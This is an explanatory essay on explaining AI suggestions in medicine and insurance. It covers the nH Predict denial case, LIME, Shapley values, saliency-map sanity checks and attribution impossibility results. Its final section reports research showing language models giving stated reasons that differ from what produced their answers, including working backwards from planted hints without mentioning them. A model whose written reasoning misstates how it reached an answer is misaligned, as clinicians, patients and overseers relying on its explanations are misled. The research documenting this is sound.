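# Explanations of clinical and administrative AI suggestions and their value as a legal defence

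## What counts as an explanation of an AI suggestion, and who needs one?

An AI suggestion is a recommendation or prediction, made by an artificial intelligence system, that a person or organisation may act on. Clinical suggestions concern diagnosis and treatment, such as the likely cause of a shadow on a scan. Administrative suggestions concern coverage, benefits, coding and scheduling, such as the number of days a patient will need in a nursing home. Usually a doctor, an insurer or a public agency still makes the decision and is responsible for it, and sometimes has to defend it in court years later.

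Researchers call many of the models behind these suggestions black boxes. Someone with full access to such a model could write out every step of its arithmetic, but the result might be millions of numbers, and no doctor or judge could learn from them why a patient got a particular output. Computer scientists have built methods to make outputs easier to understand, and some lawmakers want to make explanations compulsory, but whether clinicians need them is still disputed. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications that argued the point and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. It also found no universal definition of "explainability", which probably explains some of the disagreement, since people on opposite sides often mean different things by the word.

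### Two suggestions

The clinical example is an experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In it, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed twenty patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. A control group worked alone. The other three groups saw suggestions from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model (a system that generates text and, here, also reads images) that newer models have long since overtaken. One group received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second received five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification. The third received a chain of thought, meaning step-by-step reasoning that ends in a diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in, so the radiologists had to work out for themselves which suggestions to reject.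 GPT-4's plain diagnosis was right in 75% of the cases and its diagnosis with a chain of thought in 80%.

The administrative example is a real dispute that Ross and Herman (2023) reported for the health news outlet STAT. In 2019 Frances Walter, aged 85, was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, covered her under Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the US public insurance programme for older people. It had hired a company called NaviHealth to manage nursing-home care. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, matches a patient to similar people in a database of six million earlier patients, using details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and predicts the length of stay. It predicted 16.6 days for Walter. On the 17th day the insurer stopped paying, although medical notes from that month show that she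 could not dress, reach the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was due thousands of dollars.

NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that it uses the tool only as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to make coverage determinations. On its website, the company attributes those determinations to Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. But Ross and Herman obtained records in which a naviHealth medical director, two days before the denial, cited the 16.6 days while asserting that Walter no longer met the criteria. So before anyone explains the number, they need to establish what part, if any, it played in the decision.

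### Three things with one name

*System documentation* is information about a tool as a whole: its purpose, training data, tests, error rates and limits. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) sets out ten headings for what clinicians should know about a model. These include the patients it is intended for, its accuracy compared with simpler models, any trial in real clinical settings (a harder test than old records), the conditions in which it performs worse, and how to report a harmful result. The paper suggests giving clinicians the essentials on a "model facts" sheet.

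A *model explanation* is an account of why a model gave a particular output. For a scan, it may be a heat map of the regions that most influenced the result. For a length-of-stay prediction, it could be a list of how much each input contributed, and for a language model it is usually the chain of thought. A short decision tree needs no separate explanation, because anyone can follow the branches. For more complex models, a separate procedure often generates the explanation after the output, and researchers call this a post-hoc explanation.

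A *statement of reasons* is the justification that the responsible person or institution gives for a decision. It must connect the facts of the case to a rule or a professional judgement. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, a study of what decision records should contain, draws on earlier scholarship to distinguish an account of how a decision came about from the reasons that make it acceptable. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) applies the same distinction to credit scoring. It argues that formulas and numerical weights are of no use to the person affected, and neither is being told only that an AI system was involved.

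Official guidance does not always divide explanations in the same way. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. The guidance has been under review since a new data law came into force in June 2025. It distinguishes process-based explanations, which cover how a system is governed across its design and use, from outcome-based explanations, which cover what happened in a particular decision. An outcome-based explanation could be a model explanation, a statement of reasons or both. The Alan Turing Institute adds that when a person uses an AI output to help make a decision, the individual affected should learn how and why the decision-maker reached that judgement.

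A model explanation, a statement of reasons and system documentation can each exist without the others. Suppose a radiologist receives GPT-4's bare diagnosis, studies the scan, agrees, and writes up the findings that support it. The patient's file then contains a good statement of reasons but no record of why GPT-4 produced the diagnosis. If the radiologist instead receives a chain of thought and copies only its last line into the report, the file contains no reasons, and the model explanation exists only until someone closes the window. GPT-4's score of 75% is a limited form of system documentation, and a radiologist who knows it still cannot tell which five of the twenty diagnoses are wrong.

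The stated reason in Walter's case was that she had recovered enough to fall outside Medicare's criteria, but she had no explanation of the prediction. NaviHealth's software generates a six-page report for each patient, but judging by Ross and Herman's description, it consists of numbers and graphs, so it is more a longer output than an explanation of one. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, told them that clients never see the report and that she often finds it only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth said that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients. System documentation was also missing, since the company had published no study of nH Predict's performance in practice, though even an excellent study that gave the average error in days for every age group would not have told Walter why her own figure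 was 16.6.

A statement of reasons can also contain almost no information. *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* (KFF Health News, 2023) compared notices that two patients had received from different Medicare Advantage plans and found some identical text. Both notices mentioned a review by the plan's medical director but gave no name or specialty, and both omitted the conditions that made it hard for the patient to manage at home. One of the patients, Judith Sullivan, could not climb stairs and had a surgical wound that needed a new dressing every day. Neither fact appeared in her notice or her nH Predict report. Sullivan still lost before an administrative law judge, even though the insurer sent nobody to the hearing, so a poor explanation does not by itself win the patient's case.

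### Faithful and plausible explanations

A model explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that the two should be kept apart, because an explanation can have either property without the other. People often give plausible but unfaithful explanations of themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) made famous a study in which shoppers judged articles of clothing laid out in a row. According to the summary in *The limits of introspection*, they chose the right-most article four times as often as the left-most, whichever garment lay there, and then credited the fabric. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare add that no shopper mentioned position and that virtually all denied its influence when the researchers asked. The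 shoppers were not lying, but the reason they gave was not the real one. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind. The judge cannot detect the problem by reading carefully, because a reader's approval measures plausibility. Researchers have to test faithfulness through indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

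The same doubt applies to statements of reasons. Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, point out that doctors sometimes rely on intuition, and that their account of a treatment plan may be partly a narrative they construct afterwards to fit the decision to a valid line of reasoning. An insurer's medical director who followed a prediction and then wrote "sufficiently recovered" would be doing something similar.

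### What each recipient needs

A clinician has to judge whether to follow a suggestion, often within minutes. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, surveyed 46 radiologists and trainees, of whom 42 called explainability a precondition for trust. If a model contradicted their own diagnosis, 26 said they would study its explanation, and only three would dismiss its answer. But most respondents also said that an unexplained model could have a place in their work if it consistently performed about as well as radiologists. They ranked performance as the most important factor in judging a model's outputs, followed by the model's confidence and then the quality of the explanation, and 78% considered testing at other sites crucial. The sample was small and came from one metropolitan area, and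 the survey recorded only what people expected to do. Still, it suggests that radiologists who ask for "explainability" also want substantial system documentation. Blackman and Veerapen similarly argue that a clinician can compare the patient with the population in the training data, and weigh the output against everything else in the case, without any model explanation.

Patients need different explanations depending on what they have to decide. Someone choosing a treatment needs its risks, benefits and alternatives in ordinary language. Some authors in Blackman and Veerapen's review think the patient should also learn which features drove the model's output. Others reply that consent has never required an understanding of mechanism, and that doctors prescribe many drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Someone contesting a denial of cover, as Walter was, needs to know which criterion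 they failed, on what evidence, and how to challenge the finding. A list of input weights might have helped Walter spot a mistake, such as a wrong entry for her living situation, but she could not have based an appeal on the weights themselves.

Regulators assess a tool across everyone it affects, so system documentation matters most to them. Model explanations can still reveal flaws that don't show up in an accuracy figure. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. Such a model might score well on old records but fail once visiting habits changed.

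Courts need explanations to judge past events. To decide whether a clinician was at fault, a court needs to know what the clinician saw and did. If the tool may have been defective, the court's experts may want training data, validation results and approval documents more than any heat map, as one author in Blackman and Veerapen's review argues. To decide whether a public body acted lawfully, a court examines the body's own reasons.

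### The legal terms

Claims against clinicians are usually for *negligence*. The patient must show that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the *standard of care* and so caused harm. That standard is the conduct expected of a reasonably competent professional. It applies to conduct, not results, so a doctor can follow a wrong AI suggestion, or reject a right one, without being negligent. Blackman and Veerapen therefore base the test on whether the clinician's decision process was reasonable.

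The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence does not settle a point. In a negligence claim it generally lies on the patient, who must show that each element is more likely true than not. The effect of a missing explanation is therefore hard to predict. The hospital may look careless if it cannot account for a model's output, but the patient may be unable to prove the claim without finding out what happened.

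Public bodies often have a *duty to give reasons*, and the timing of those reasons matters. As Brandes recounts, US courts judge an agency's action on the grounds it invoked when it acted. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not supply new ones. EU institutions must state their reasons, and the Court of Justice treats a missing or inadequate statement as a procedural defect, even if the decision was right in substance. For English law, Brandes cites a warning that public bodies may justify decisions in retrospect, and a suggestion that officials may need a way to show that they did not simply adopt a system's output. A private insurer such as Walter's is not a public body, although Medicare's rules require it to send notices.

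*Discovery* is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. It can reveal system documentation and internal instructions that no patient would otherwise see. UnitedHealth, which bought NaviHealth in 2020, has already had to turn over internal information in a suit over nH Predict, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

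## Do explanations added after the fact show what a predictive model did?

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that suggested diagnoses and antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. It ran on several hundred if-then rules, which the researchers wrote with the help of doctors. One rule classified a gram-negative, rod-shaped organism that grows without oxygen as likely to be *Bacteroides*. A doctor who doubted a conclusion could ask how MYCIN had reached it, and the program would print the rules it had used. The explanation had to match what the program did, because it consisted of the same rules that had produced the conclusion.

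MYCIN could show a doctor exactly what it had done without showing why that was good medicine. William Clancey, who worked on the program, pointed out in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) that many of its rules omitted the medical reason behind them. One rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight, but nothing in the program recorded that the drug stains growing teeth.

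Most modern predictive models, which output a number or a label, have no list of rules to print because nobody writes their rules. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs fit a large set of past cases, and the result is usually a black box, too complex for a person to read. (Language models do write out reasons, but *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is unclear whether those reasons match what produced the answer.) For such complex models, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposes using a simpler model that approximates the original as the explanation. Much of the dispute over post-hoc explanations is about how good that approximation is.

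### LIME

The best-known early method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed for models that a user can run but not open. It works as follows:

1. Split the case into parts that a person can read, such as the symptoms in a patient's record or the patches of an image.
2. Make many variations of the case, each with some parts switched off at random.
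3. Run the model on every variation and record the output.
4. Give more weight to the variations that resemble the original case.
5. Fit a simple weighted sum, with only a few parts in it, that comes as close as possible to the recorded outputs.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the model, $g$ is a candidate stand-in, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on cases close to $x$ (closeness is $\pi_x$), and $\Omega$ penalises complicated stand-ins. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the result with a patient whom a model suspects of having flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

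LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The explanation for one post gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject, so the classifier would probably have failed on posts from elsewhere.

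LIME has limits that its inventors acknowledge. If the model behaves in a complicated way even for cases close to the one in question, there may be no weighted sum that represents it faithfully. The explanation also depends on how the input is divided into parts. Patches of an image cannot explain why a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because the colour is in all of them. And since LIME draws its variations at random, two runs on the same patient can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this source of uncertainty.

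### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To explain a model, researchers treat the inputs as the team and the output as the winnings. They start from a comparison case, switch the inputs one at a time to the patient's values, and note how much the output moves at each switch. The order can make a difference, so an input's share is its average effect over all possible orders:

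$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs that excludes input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ have the patient's values. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$ when all the inputs are put in random order. Lundberg and Lee built their method, SHAP, on this formula. They proved that, for a given way of representing missing inputs, these are the only shares that meet all three of these conditions: they add up to the output, are zero for missing inputs, and never shrink when an input's contribution grows.

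That decision about missing inputs can greatly change how much of a score is attributed to each input. Suppose an insurer's model gives a denial score of 10 if the predicted stay exceeds 14 days and the patient is over 80, and otherwise gives 0. An 85-year-old with a predicted stay of 20 days scores 10. If we compare her with a 70-year-old whose predicted stay is short, the result depends on which input we change first. Lengthening the stay first leaves the score at 0, and raising the age then adds 10. In the opposite order, age adds nothing and length of stay adds 10. Averaging the two orders gives each input 5 points. If we instead compare her with another 85-year-old whose predicted stay is short, age is the same in both cases, so length of stay gets all 10 points.

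| Comparison patient | Share for length of stay | Share for age |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or younger, short stay | 5 | 5 |
| Over 80, short stay | 10 | 0 |
| 80 or younger, long stay | 0 | 10 |

The same denial now has different "reasons", and the legally sensitive one is missing from the second row, although all the arithmetic is correct. Merrick and Taly (2019) argue in *The Explanation Game* that a Shapley value explains why the model treated this case differently from another, so it means little until one knows what the other case is.

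In practice, the patient is usually compared with a whole population, and each factor's share is averaged over its members. If all the comparison patients had short stays and nine in ten are over 80, length of stay gets 9.5 points and age 0.5. An insurer whose members are mostly very old could therefore, without intending to hide anything, get an explanation in which age barely appears, just by using its own members for comparison.

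Some versions of SHAP also give credit to inputs that the model doesn't use. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal firm whose model recommends every man and no woman, in a pool where all the good lifters are men. One version of SHAP fills in missing inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. Because any applicant who lifts well must be a man, this version splits the credit equally between sex and lifting ability. A reader would conclude that the model used lifting ability, when it used only sex.

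### Heat maps and counterfactual explanations

For scans, the usual post-hoc explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up such effects along a path from a blank image to the real one, so, like Shapley values, it needs a comparison case. Grad-CAM uses the coarser patterns in one of the network's later layers and produces blobs of colour instead of fine detail. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back from the output to the pixels, and often produces crisp maps.

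A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) use the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They consider the smallest such change ideal, although several alternatives may be more useful than one. They want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or do better next time, without anyone having to describe the model's internal workings.

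A counterfactual explanation is easier to check than a stand-in model, because anyone with access to the model can run it with the changed input and see whether the claim is true. It can still be selective. For the denial score, "a stay of 14 days or less would have scored 0" and "a patient of 80 or younger would have scored 0" are both true, and an insurer that gives only the first has again left out age. Wachter and colleagues suggest considering how easily a person could change each input, which seems sensible for loans but would favour leaving out age here. They also stress that a counterfactual describes the model's behaviour and need not reflect causes in the world. For example, a lower blood pressure reading might change a risk score without making the patient any safer.

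### How researchers test faithfulness

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the classic indirect test of faithfulness. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, until all were random. If a saliency map shows what the model learned, it should change beyond recognition. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

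Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests, but Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. In the first test, their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had scrambled many layers. The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. This resemblance explains why people find them convincing.

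Later work complicates these verdicts. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task, and Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) found in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* that it also passed on chest X-rays. So a hospital cannot assume that a method which passed on photographs of birds will pass on its own scanner's images. Passing also shows only that the maps depend on what the model learned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) claims more than this when it infers, from large changes under randomisation, that its image classifier's maps highlight what the model really sees.

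#### Chest X-rays

Arun and colleagues put eight heat-map methods through four tests on two sets of chest X-rays, and every method failed at least one. They first tested whether the maps found the abnormality. For collapsed lungs, the methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, where 1 is perfect. A single "average" mask, made by overlaying the marked areas from earlier patients and used unchanged for every new X-ray, scored 0.142, while a network trained to outline the abnormality scored 0.404. XRAI, the best of the eight at finding abnormalities, failed the randomisation test on both sets. When the researchers trained the same kind of network twice, most methods gave noticeably different maps for the same X-ray.

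*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but the hottest point on its heat map landed on the abnormality 29% less often, on average, than the point that radiologists chose. It did worst on small or complicated shapes. The model detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, scoring 0.969 where guessing would score 0.5, but the hottest point lay on the device in only 36% of cases.

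Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether an error comes from the model or the map, which limits what any localisation test can prove. If a map misses the device, it may misrepresent a model that uses the device, or it may correctly show that the model relies on something else in the picture. A map could also highlight a tumour while the model was using a hospital's label in the corner. Agreement with a radiologist makes a map plausible and useful for finding things, but doesn't establish that it shows what the model used.

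Other measures of saliency maps also have problems. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* revealed chest X-rays to a model bit by bit, starting with the areas each map ranked highest, to see how quickly the model's confidence returned. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than a random mask at 0.683. The study advised using the metric cautiously, because the maps that scored badly looked more sensible than the one that scored best. That may be right, but Adebayo and colleagues had found that how sensible a map looks is an unreliable guide.

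Recent research has not settled the question. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review from 2026, found 14 studies. Five judged their explanations only by whether they looked right. Seven more measured them, but only on their own data, and none tested how the explanations affected the people who read the scans.

#### Disagreement between methods

When two methods explain the same output differently, a user has to choose between them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such disagreements. One had seen a loan denial where one method showed that a past bankruptcy contributed to the denial and another showed the opposite. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on criminal-justice records, credit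 applications, news text and photographs. On news text, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with large patches, but the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and another gradient method had almost no correlation (0.001).

None of this data was medical, and disagreement does not prove that any particular method is wrong, since the rows of the denial-score table disagree and are all correct. Worryingly, when Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted to having no way of deciding. Someone who wants a particular explanation can also try different methods until one gives it, and a developer can build a model so that its explanations hide a factor it uses.

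#### Mathematical limits

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of these failures are not accidents of implementation. They considered a user who wants to know how the model would respond to a modest change in one input, for instance whether its score would rise or fall. The theorem covers methods whose shares add up to the difference from a comparison case and which treat separate effects separately. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients qualify. For reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, any rule for answering the question from the shares alone satisfies

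$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the rule correctly answers yes and no, taken over the worst cases. A coin toss does equally well.

This is because the shares also depend on how the model behaves near the comparison cases, far from the patient. Someone could change the model there to produce almost any share without changing its behaviour around the patient. A share of zero therefore does not mean that the input is irrelevant. In the denial score example, age got 0 in the second row, yet a patient of 79 would not have been denied.

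The theorem is about worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the methods do better on ordinary models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients still performed close to guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. For linear models, all the methods give the right answer. As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model many times with changed inputs. For a model with ten inputs whose output cannot jump abruptly, about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, without false alarms.

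A newer theorem concerns inputs that carry much the same information, as a mobility score and a self-care score might. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can at once be faithful to the model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it always places one input above the other. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce equally accurate models, one relying more on mobility and the other on self-care. A ranking faithful to both models has to change from one to the other, so a ranking that stays the same must either misdescribe one of them or declare a tie. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this kind of instability.

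The proposed remedy is to average the Shapley values of at least 25 separately trained models and report ties where they exist, which reduces reversals to below 1%. That is good advice for studying what matters in the data, but it helps less with a disputed output, because one model produced that output and the average also describes the others. The theorem is about a model's overall ranking of inputs, and a ranking computed for one fixed model won't flip by itself. But a vendor that retrains its tool every year could report a different leading factor each time, even if the tool's accuracy never changed.

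### Should hospitals and insurers use interpretable models instead?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin says that explaining opaque models after the fact is a mistake when the stakes are high. A perfectly faithful stand-in would be equivalent to the original model, she argues, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler stand-in must be wrong somewhere. If it matches the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Rudin also denies that making a model interpretable usually requires giving up accuracy, at least where the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure. Blackman and Veerapen quote a further argument for interpretable models, that many seemingly powerful models owe their scores to quirks of the benchmark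 data and that a more constrained model may perform better on other data.

The standard example comes from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another method, which produced readable rules from the same data, had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. This was true of the records, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Sending them home on that basis could have killed them. The researchers suspected that the network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that they could not see, and decided against using it on patients.

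Rich Caruana, who had trained that network, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their new model gives each input its own curve, plus a few curves for pairs of inputs, and adds up the results. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. It also learned the asthma effect, but now a doctor could see the effect on a graph and remove it. This is strong evidence for readable models, but the doctors noticed the asthma effect because they already knew it was absurd. They might have missed a misleading pattern that sounded reasonable.

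The main reply is that in many tasks the individual inputs mean nothing on their own. A pixel has no medical meaning, so a radiologist would learn nothing from even a short formula over pixels, and deep networks have generally been more accurate on images than simpler models. The philosopher Alex London, whom Blackman and Veerapen identify as a figurehead for those who put accuracy first, adds that preferring a less accurate test harms patients' health and sometimes kills them. An opposing author in the same review objects that a more accurate model does not automatically make patients healthier, because people respond differently to a machine's output than to their own judgement.

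Researchers have been trying to narrow the gap for images. Six of the 14 studies in the 2026 mammography review used designs meant to be interpretable, and the classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* shows how much each patch of the picture contributes. If a hospital only needs to locate an abnormality, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to mark it, so that the hospital can check the output against radiologists' markings. These approaches make an image model easier to inspect, though someone still has to interpret each patch by eye. Anyone can read the inputs to a length-of-stay prediction, so Rudin's argument applies much more strongly to this kind of administrative suggestion than to a scan.

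### Do post-hoc explanations justify trust?

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that explanations added after the fact do not show what a predictive model did, at least for individual patients. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what an explanation shows and what its reader takes it to mean. A heat map for pneumonia may highlight a region that contains a cloudy patch of lung, the edge of the heart and an artery. It does not show which of these mattered or whether the model used any of them properly, and clinicians tend to assume that the model relied on what they would look for themselves. The three recommend basing trust on thorough testing with patients from different hospitals instead.

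Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021). They argue that a stand-in model gives users a false sense of understanding and, because it may be unfaithful, does little for accountability. They want regulators to focus on whether a tool is safe and effective in use, with clinical trials if necessary. More recent evidence is consistent with their worry about false understanding. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues found across 51 studies that feature attributions improved clinicians' impressions of a tool more often than they demonstrably improved clinicians' decisions.

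Defenders of explanations answer that developers do use them to find faults in models, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the newsgroup posts, and Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that use. Defenders also argue that testing is less reassuring than it sounds. An author in Blackman and Veerapen's review cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that surpassed specialists during development but then could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen reply that good documentation of the training data and tests would reveal such weaknesses, and that a wrong answer can still come with a rational-looking explanation. Their reply seems right for the Thai hospital, since a heat map would not have made the poorly lit images gradable.

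Doctors also rationalise their decisions, as people point out. That is a reason to be more suspicious of doctors' explanations, but it does not make a heat map more faithful to what the model did.

The criticism by Babic and his colleagues probably applies much less to direct experiments on a model than to approximations of it. If a lawyer wants to know whether age affected a denial score, someone can run the same version of the model on the same inputs, with only the age changed to 79. The result is a fact about that model, and it would reveal the factor that the second Shapley calculation left out. This works only if someone kept the right version of the model and the vendor allows access to it, which it may refuse on grounds of trade secrecy. The experiment also explains only the score. As in Frances Walter's case, whether the insurer acted on the score is a separate question.

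## Are a language model's stated reasons the ones behind its answer?

Language models can explain their suggestions without a separate tool such as LIME. When a doctor describes a patient, a model may list the important findings, compare a few diagnoses and choose one, much as a clinician's note would. The model produces these reasons in the same way as the answer, by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. MYCIN's printed rules were a record of how it reached its answer. A language model's reasons look like such a record but may not be one, so someone has to check whether they match what produced the answer.

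Researchers often don't check whether a language model's stated reasons are the ones behind its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 relied on the written reasoning as an account of the model's computation, so their methods or safety arguments would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. For a chain of thought to be faithful, Barez and colleagues require it to name all the important factors and correctly describe how they led to the answer, but not to list every calculation.

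### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, based on all the text so far. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore affect it. A justification the user requests afterwards cannot have affected the answer, although it may still describe the causes correctly.

A language model's stated reasons are sometimes not the ones behind its answer. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. It combined a memorised pattern, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60", with a calculation of the sum. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

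Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also misrepresent how it reached that answer. The same research team gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but the internal trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

### Planting a hint

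Few people can trace a model's internal calculations, so most tests of faithfulness use only its inputs and outputs. In one method, researchers ask a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to Barez and colleagues. The explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed reasons for whatever answer the model had picked.

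In 2025 Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's about 39% of the time.

These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested similar hints on 12 openly available reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 now scored 74.8%, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. Of the 10,276 responses that a hint had changed, one automated marker found an acknowledgement in 69.7% and another in 82.6%. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. The reasoning mentioned a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9%, and the model's own supposed earlier answer 35.5%. The last two have counterparts in a hospital,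 where a referral letter may name a suspected diagnosis and last year's notes may contain another.

Tests on medical questions gave similar results. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, on 100 exam questions. When the prompt included a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option between 74% and 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these tests, and the other two models' almost never did. Mentioning the hint did little to prevent the error, since Claude still chose the wrong option 80% of the time. However, a version of Turpin's position trick had almost no effect on any of the three, so later models don't always share the weaknesses of older ones.

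### Changing a fact that the model cites

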